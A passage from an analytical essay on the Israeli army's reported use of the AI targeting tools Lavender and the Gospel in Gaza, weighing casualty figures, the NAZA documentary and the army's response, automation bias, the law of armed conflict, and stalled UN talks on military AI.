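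Before these investigations appeared, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott argued in *Expedient or Reckless?*, an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, that the two accounts were largely compatible. He wrote that the army was describing the tools' purpose and how targeting should work, while Abraham's sources were describing how people used the tools in a hurry. Elliott noted that the army had not explicitly denied the reported 20-second checks.

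Elliott also used the army's announcements to work out the pace. The army reported hitting 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guessed that about ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any time, which would give each one about 17 minutes per target. This calculation proves less than it seems to, because officers had researched many of those targets before the war, and the 100 hours ended well before the army is said to have approved automatic use of Lavender's lists.

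Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in the comments that not every target file needs a lawyer and that urgent strikes can use a shorter estimate of civilian harm. Cox also warned against treating unnamed sources' claims as established fact. These are fair points about the arithmetic and the sourcing, but the Times's later findings on how units differed fit Elliott's main argument.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* revises its author's earlier argument, made after the first reports, that the Gospel played a limited role. It concludes that the reporting on Lavender challenged many of the assumptions behind that argument and that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It adds that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

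### What the casualty figures can show

Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, according to *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023). Airwars, a London-based monitoring group that Kingsley and his colleagues cite, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. That was almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere since its founding a decade earlier.

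In August 2025 Abraham and the Guardian published figures from a classified military intelligence database. By May 2025 it listed about 8,900 militants as dead, 7,330 of them with certainty and 1,570 as "probably dead", according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. Middle East Eye explains that the 83% comes from comparing this total with the roughly 53,000 deaths Gaza's health ministry had counted by then. The listed militants made up 17% of those deaths, and the rest were, on this reckoning, civilians.

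The subtraction counts everyone killed as a civilian unless the army had named them as a militant. If the army had also killed 5,000 fighters without identifying them, the civilian share would fall to about 74%. Including bodies still under the rubble could raise it. The reporters obtained the totals without the names or the intelligence behind them, so they couldn't check individual entries.

Even if every militant the database recorded as dead had been on Lavender's list, they would account for only about a quarter of the 37,000 names on it at its peak. But intelligence staff had reportedly stopped checking whether strikes on junior militants succeeded, so some of these militants' deaths may never have entered the database.

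None of these figures can isolate the effect of the software, because too much else changed at the same time. In October 2023 the army expanded the list of people it would bomb, raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept, made warning shots optional and dropped many one-ton bombs. Displaced families were crowding into the houses that remained. A researcher would need to compare strikes that began with a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel with similar strikes that did not, and the army hasn't released records that identify them. GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute, also concludes that it is impossible to tell whether the destruction would have been the same without AI.

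Later figures are a further reason for caution. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports, using data from the conflict monitor Acled, that about 15 of every 16 Palestinians killed by the Israeli military between March and September 2025 were civilians. Abraham's sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped marking junior militants in bulk for strikes on their homes. If they were right, the civilian share of deaths could be extremely high without that practice.

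### What it means to calculate civilian deaths

The documentary *NAZA* revived an argument about why the army estimates civilian harm. The film's official synopsis at the Venice festival refers to "calculated mass killing". The Media Line, an American news agency, objected in *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, published by The Jerusalem Post, that calculating civilian harm is not in itself evidence of targeting civilians, since an army has to estimate the harm in order to limit it.

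Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert, told the agency that software can help a planner choose how to strike a building. A bomb that hits one side may damage the house next door, for example, while one from another direction may hit only open ground. The article also pointed out that Abraham's own Lavender report treats such a check as a condition for bombing, since B. said that a strike remained "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

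Abraham and Szor answer with testimony from soldiers, who say in the film that each potential strike on an alleged militant gets a "NAZA number", the number of civilian deaths the army will accept, as the Columbia Journalism Review reports. A baby counts the same as an adult. On this account, officers use the calculation to get permission to kill a known number of civilians. The film also includes testimony from the officer who cleared strikes while he could hear families at home.

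The two sides are partly talking about different numbers. One is the estimate of how many civilians a strike will kill, and the other is the limit on how many it may kill. An estimate protects people only if the limit is low enough to stop some strikes. B. found it very hard to attack when the limit was five. With a limit of 20 and a model that could miss dozens of people in a house, the same procedure would have stopped far fewer strikes.

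The Media Line is right that the existence of a calculation proves nothing about intent. It also accepts that the serious dispute is over the limits and the reliability of the estimates, and the Times's evidence on those questions mostly supports Abraham. But accepting civilian deaths in advance is different from seeking them, so the film's larger claim depends on testimony about what officers were trying to achieve.

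### The official response to *NAZA*

The film premiered in Venice on 10 September 2026 and won the Special Jury Prize. Four days later the army's spokesman, Effie Defrin, called its allegations "false and distorted" and asked for a full screening, according to i24NEWS's *IDF Spokesperson rejects allegations in 'NAZA' film, calls for full screening* (2026).

The same day, the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, told the army's top lawyer to examine possible legal measures over the film and the people involved in it, Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *‘Blood libel’*. These could extend to interviewees who had disclosed classified intelligence. Zamir also set up a team under the head of the Planning Directorate to counter the allegations, with help from experts in Israel and abroad. Officials were particularly worried about Unit 8200, which works with foreign intelligence services and whose veterans have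 business ties around the world.

Zamir said that, "based on what has been published thus far," the film rested on "blood libels, deliberate distortions of reality" and false accusations against soldiers. At the same time, the army began to examine whether anyone had leaked classified material to the film-makers. The inquiry suggests that the army thought some of the witnesses might have had access to secrets. It doesn't confirm the film's claims, since a witness can reveal a real secret and still misdescribe the policy around it.

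Reports differed on how far the legal action had gone. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Chief peruses investigation into 'NAZA' film, seeks Shin Bet support* reported that Zamir had instructed the army's top lawyer to open an investigation. But according to a Haaretz report cited by the Columbia Journalism Review, when the Shin Bet security service asked the army that week whether it had begun one, the army said it had not. The army had not decided whether to investigate, because its officials had not seen the film.

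Culture minister Miki Zohar went further and accused Abraham and Szor of treason. Netanyahu said he planned a law to raise defamation damages "twentyfold" and another measure to "revoke the citizenship of anyone who defames IDF soldiers". He requested prosecutions in October. Crowds gathered outside the Szor family's home, and some chanted for the death penalty.

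## Human review, the law and the debate over military AI

If Lavender's list held 37,000 names and 10% of them were wrong, as the officers' figures suggest, it would have included 3,700 people with no link to an armed group. The error rate came from a sample of several hundred names. If the sample was 300, chance alone could shift the rate by a little over 3 percentage points either way, giving a range of about 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names.

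The true number could lie outside that range, because the list changed whenever the army moved the threshold. Lowering it adds people with lower ratings, who are less likely to be militants if the ratings are at all accurate. If the army added 10,000 such names and only 70% were right, the list would gain 3,000 more errors and its overall accuracy would fall from 90% to about 86%. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, describes the same trade-off in facial recognition, where a lower threshold produces more false matches and a higher one misses more of the people the operator wants to find.

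The figure of 3,700 is not a death toll, because the army struck only some of the people on the list and the calculation leaves out the relatives and neighbours who died with them.

At 20 seconds a name, one officer would need about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days, to check all 37,000 names. The check would remove any women but could not catch men whom Lavender had marked in error, so if all 3,700 wrongly marked people were men, they would all pass. The Washington Post's range is three minutes to five hours a name. At three minutes, the list would take 1,850 hours, which a hundred analysts could finish in less than three working days. At five hours, they would need 231 working days.

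### Over-trust or orders

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Human Rights Watch attributes it partly to a belief that machines are more neutral than people, and cites studies in which users kept relying on automated output when other information contradicted it. B. showed some signs of this bias. He trusted the program more than a grieving soldier, and he said officers stopped checking carefully once they saw that the program was usually right.

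But most of what the officers described can be explained without bias. They said the army tested the list, accepted the error rate and told officers that they didn't need to look at the intelligence. An officer can follow that instruction without trusting the machine. The source who thought junior militants weren't worth an analyst's time knew that some of the names were wrong. An April 2024 article in The Conversation cites another Israeli intelligence officer, who was talking about workload when they told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

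Training might help an analyst who trusts a score too much, but it won't help one whose superiors have told him to skip the check. In that case, the superiors bear most of the responsibility.

Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, worries about soldiers trusting machines too little as well as too much. In the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), he writes that soldiers often trust their own instincts over a machine and may discount good information. He finds reports that analysts accept whatever the systems produce "especially troubling", and suggests laziness, dismissive attitudes, bias towards machines or incompetence as possible causes. He doesn't consider the explanation Abraham's sources gave, which was an order to accept the output.

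Both explanations could be true, each of different units. The New York Times found that some units treated anyone listed in Lavender as a confirmed militant, which the army said was against its policy. If the army is right about its policy, too much trust in the system or local habit explains those units' conduct better than an order from the top.

### Distinction

Schmitt and the army's critics apply the same rules of war, but they start from different accounts of what officers did.

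The law presumes that a person is a civilian. Human Rights Watch argues that Lavender reverses this presumption by treating people as suspicious for contacts and habits that are neither illegal nor threatening. It believes that Lavender, or a program built on the same technology, uses *positive-unlabeled learning*, which trains on suspected militants and many unlabeled people, but not on confirmed civilians.

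The legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak concluded in a June 2026 paper that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of international law. In *‘Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system’* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, they describe Lavender's score as a measure of statistical likeness. Woodcock says it indicates the probability of "membership in or closeness to" a militant group. Membership and closeness are very different in law, since a militant's brother is close to him but is still a civilian.

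Every judgement based on intelligence is uncertain to some degree, and the law doesn't require certainty. According to Schmitt, an attacker needs reasonable grounds to believe that a person is a lawful target. A defender of the reported practice could argue that 90% accuracy meets that standard. But 90% is an average over the whole list, and a man whose rating barely clears the threshold may be much less likely to be a militant. An officer who never looks at why Lavender marked a man can't tell whether he is one of these weaker cases.

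Schmitt defends a different use of Lavender from the one the officers described. In his example, an analyst already suspects a man because of an intercepted call about a rocket attack, and queries Lavender for everything else the army has on him. The program then gathers evidence that a tired analyst might have missed, which should reduce mistakes. In the officers' account, Lavender started with almost everyone in Gaza and picked out suspects from among them.

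Schmitt acknowledges that he is discussing the tools in the abstract, with no first-hand knowledge of how the army uses them. He follows the army's version in describing Lavender as a database with no predictive function. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan also rely on later safeguards, according to Elliott, and call the use of such tools only "a very preliminary" part of targeting. If those checks took place, the case against Lavender is much weaker.

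Human Rights Watch says that if officers acted on the systems' recommendations without enough scrutiny or further information, as Abraham reported, and civilians came to harm, Israeli forces would be violating the laws of war, and the attacks could amount to war crimes. The conclusion depends on the officers' conduct because the law applies to what they did with a score.

### Precautions

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the duty to verify a target applies at every stage of the process, not only when an analyst looks at a name. An army decides which groups it may lawfully attack, chooses a method and a set of features for sorting people into those groups, sorts them, and then has to find each person. If the duty didn't cover every stage, Wolf argues, careless work at one could undo careful work at another. He gives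 the example of an air force that correctly establishes that a factory is a military target, then orders its pilots to fly so high that they can't tell it from the civilian factories nearby.

The reported practice had weaknesses at several of these stages. The 90% figure measured only how often Lavender classified people correctly. Even if a name was right, the tracking software could still lead officers to the wrong man, or to a home when the target wasn't there. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that works like "Where's Daddy?", and warned that phone location data can't reliably show where a particular person is.

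An army has to take only *feasible* precautions. Wolf reads this as allowing commanders to consider military disadvantages, such as delay, risk to their own troops and fighters who escape. On this reading, they must take a precaution if its benefit to civilians outweighs those disadvantages. So a slower method that marks fewer civilians may be legally required, but not always. Wolf uses Lavender as an illustration and takes no position on whether the army used it as Abraham reported.

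Israeli defenders of Lavender stress the need for speed. In *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, an opinion piece for the Israeli outlet Arutz Sheva, Neustein (2026) argues that foreign governments were pressing Israel to finish quickly while Hamas held more than 240 hostages. She says analysts could not have produced tens of thousands of targets by hand within weeks, and that the alternative to Lavender was to flatten whole areas with imprecise artillery.

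Militaries face real time pressure, which may well justify using software to sort intelligence. But it is a poor reason to spend only 20 seconds on each name, because a hundred analysts could have spent three minutes on every one within a few days. The men were also at home, not firing at Israeli troops. Schmitt accepts that an analyst can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, but thinks verifying a suspected fighter who is not in a firefight requires "far greater effort". By that standard, the check B. described was inadequate unless someone else examined the man's identity later.

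UN satellite analysis found that about 78% of all buildings in Gaza had been damaged by July 2025, according to Ben Daniel (2026) in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. This contradicts Neustein's claim that Lavender prevented Gaza from being flattened.

The tools could still help an army that wanted to use them carefully. *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, from the American defence research organisation CNA, draws on an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents. The analysis identified 12 ways in which military operations harm civilians and concluded that AI could at least partly reduce all of them. Schmitt goes further and suggests that failing to use such a system might sometimes breach the duty to take precautions. For instance, if planners know which part of a building Hamas uses, they can choose a weapon that spares the rest. But commanders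 must be willing to pay for that weapon, and by C.'s account they were not when the target was a junior militant.

### Proportionality

Schmitt notes that neither the Gospel nor Lavender estimates civilian deaths, so whether a strike is lawful under this rule depends on other software and on the people who approve the strike. The law does not forbid bombing a militant at home if the strike complies with this rule.

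Officers who approve every strike below a single limit on expected civilian deaths treat a rocket engineer and a warehouse guard as equally valuable targets. They also ignore the possibility that the target was misidentified. If one target in ten is a civilian, the expected military advantage of each strike is lower, because killing a civilian brings none.

Dorsey (2025), a specialist in international law, argues that commanders must exhaust the available precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. On that view, an officer should first ask whether the army could attack the target somewhere else or with a smaller bomb, and only then weigh the deaths it couldn't avoid. A. described the army bombing homes "as a first option", which suggests that officers often didn't consider these alternatives first.

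### Software or policy

People set the rules that made these strikes so deadly. Commanders decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, to let the air force bomb him at home and to allow the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians along with him. Wolf thinks Lavender probably had no part in the decision to treat every member as a target.

The 2021 war also suggests that policy mattered more than software. Unit 8200 was already using a tool to find militants then, according to Colonel Yoav's lecture, but the army did not begin mass strikes on the homes of junior militants until commanders later changed the rules.

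But the new rules might not have had the same effect without the software. An academic response to the Gospel report, 4S's *The Algorithmically Accelerated Killing Machine*, argues that a more permissive bombing policy required a constant supply of targets, which the Gospel helped to provide. It adds that the war changed the argument for AI targeting from greater accuracy to faster destruction.

Writing in +972 Magazine on 30 November 2026, Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders intended mass killing from the start and that AI gave them the means. He begins with the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. In that account, Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, reported that the air force had hit 1,500 targets, and Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. When Halevi said the army didn't have that many approved targets, Netanyahu replied, "I don't care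 about targets," and told him to bring down buildings.

Neustein defends the war that Ben Daniel calls a genocide, but both say the army could not have produced targets on this scale by hand. Their agreement makes that claim more credible, though it doesn't establish that the army needed AI to kill on this scale. According to the newspaper, Netanyahu wanted buildings bombed with or without approved targets, and an air force can destroy a district without knowing who lives there.

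Ben Daniel's second argument is more persuasive. He writes that the software made mass bombing look like thousands of separate decisions, each of which lawyers could defend. The laws of war apply to each attack separately, so a thousand strikes that each stayed within a limit of 20 civilian deaths could kill 20,000 civilians. An army could do the same with paper files, but preparing them would take much longer.

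Abraham's emphasis has also moved from the machine towards the people who used it. The headline of his 2024 article called Lavender "the AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza". Its opening, which Transcend reposted, gives the program "a central role" in the bombing, especially early in the war. The article also covered the strikes on homes and the limits on civilian deaths, so he already had most of the evidence about policy. The film *NAZA* gives more weight to what commanders intended. Neustein complains that it turned the debate "almost exclusively" to AI. That may be true of the coverage, but the film-makers did not put their own emphasis on AI.

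### How the reports travelled

On 5 April 2024, two days after the Lavender article appeared, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was deeply troubled by reports that Israel was using AI to help identify targets in Gaza. Ten days later, UN experts deplored the use of "purported AI" to commit "domicide", the mass destruction of homes, in a statement that *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) cites. The word "purported" shows they were responding to press reports they had not confirmed.

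Human Rights Watch then did its own research. It reports that it sent the army detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answer when it published its findings that September (Human Rights Watch, 2024). It called for impartial investigations into whether the tools had unlawfully contributed to civilian deaths. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), its briefing for UN talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, draws on the same research and warns that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it. The briefing is the clearest documented link from Abraham's reporting to a UN process, although it doesn't show that any government changed its position.

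The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had already warned that soldiers under pressure may rely too heavily on fast digital systems, and Human Rights Watch applied that warning to the tools used in Gaza.

Lavender has become a standard example in academic work. *Mind the Gap* (2024), on the spread of AI models into military surveillance and targeting, cites Abraham's article. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) calls Lavender one of the most notable and widely reported systems for recommending targets. Wolf was drawn to Abraham's reporting because it gave a rare detailed account of how an army might use such a system.

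Some later accounts of Lavender are less accurate than Abraham's reporting. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) lists "a 10% identification error margin" among the features that make Lavender dangerous. The officers' figure came from a single early sample, so it isn't a fixed property of the program. Netzpolitik's introduction to its interview with Woodcock and Rehak describes Lavender as detecting vehicles and other objects in real time, which none of Abraham's sources said.

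Campaigners against autonomous weapons also cite the systems. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* gives the Gospel and Lavender as examples of the impact of these weapons, although neither program fits the piece's own definition of an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons, says the Israeli tools are not among them.

That distinction limits what the main UN weapons talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, could do about Lavender. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the talks' expert group has been working on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature". A ban on weapons that attack without human approval would not cover a program whose recommendations an officer approves in 20 seconds. The wording of a draft resolution that the UN General Assembly backed in 2023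 would not cover it either. The Conversation quotes the draft as requiring that algorithms not be "in full control" of decisions to kill, and B. still had to approve each name.

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, wants states to deal with AI-led targeting systems as well as autonomous weapons. It says the pattern so far has been more attacks with "scant human evaluation".

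The latest round of weapons talks ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats named Israel among the other countries that resisted binding rules. The 128 countries in the convention agreed to "elaborate" an instrument that may or may not be binding, and their experts will report back in 2028.
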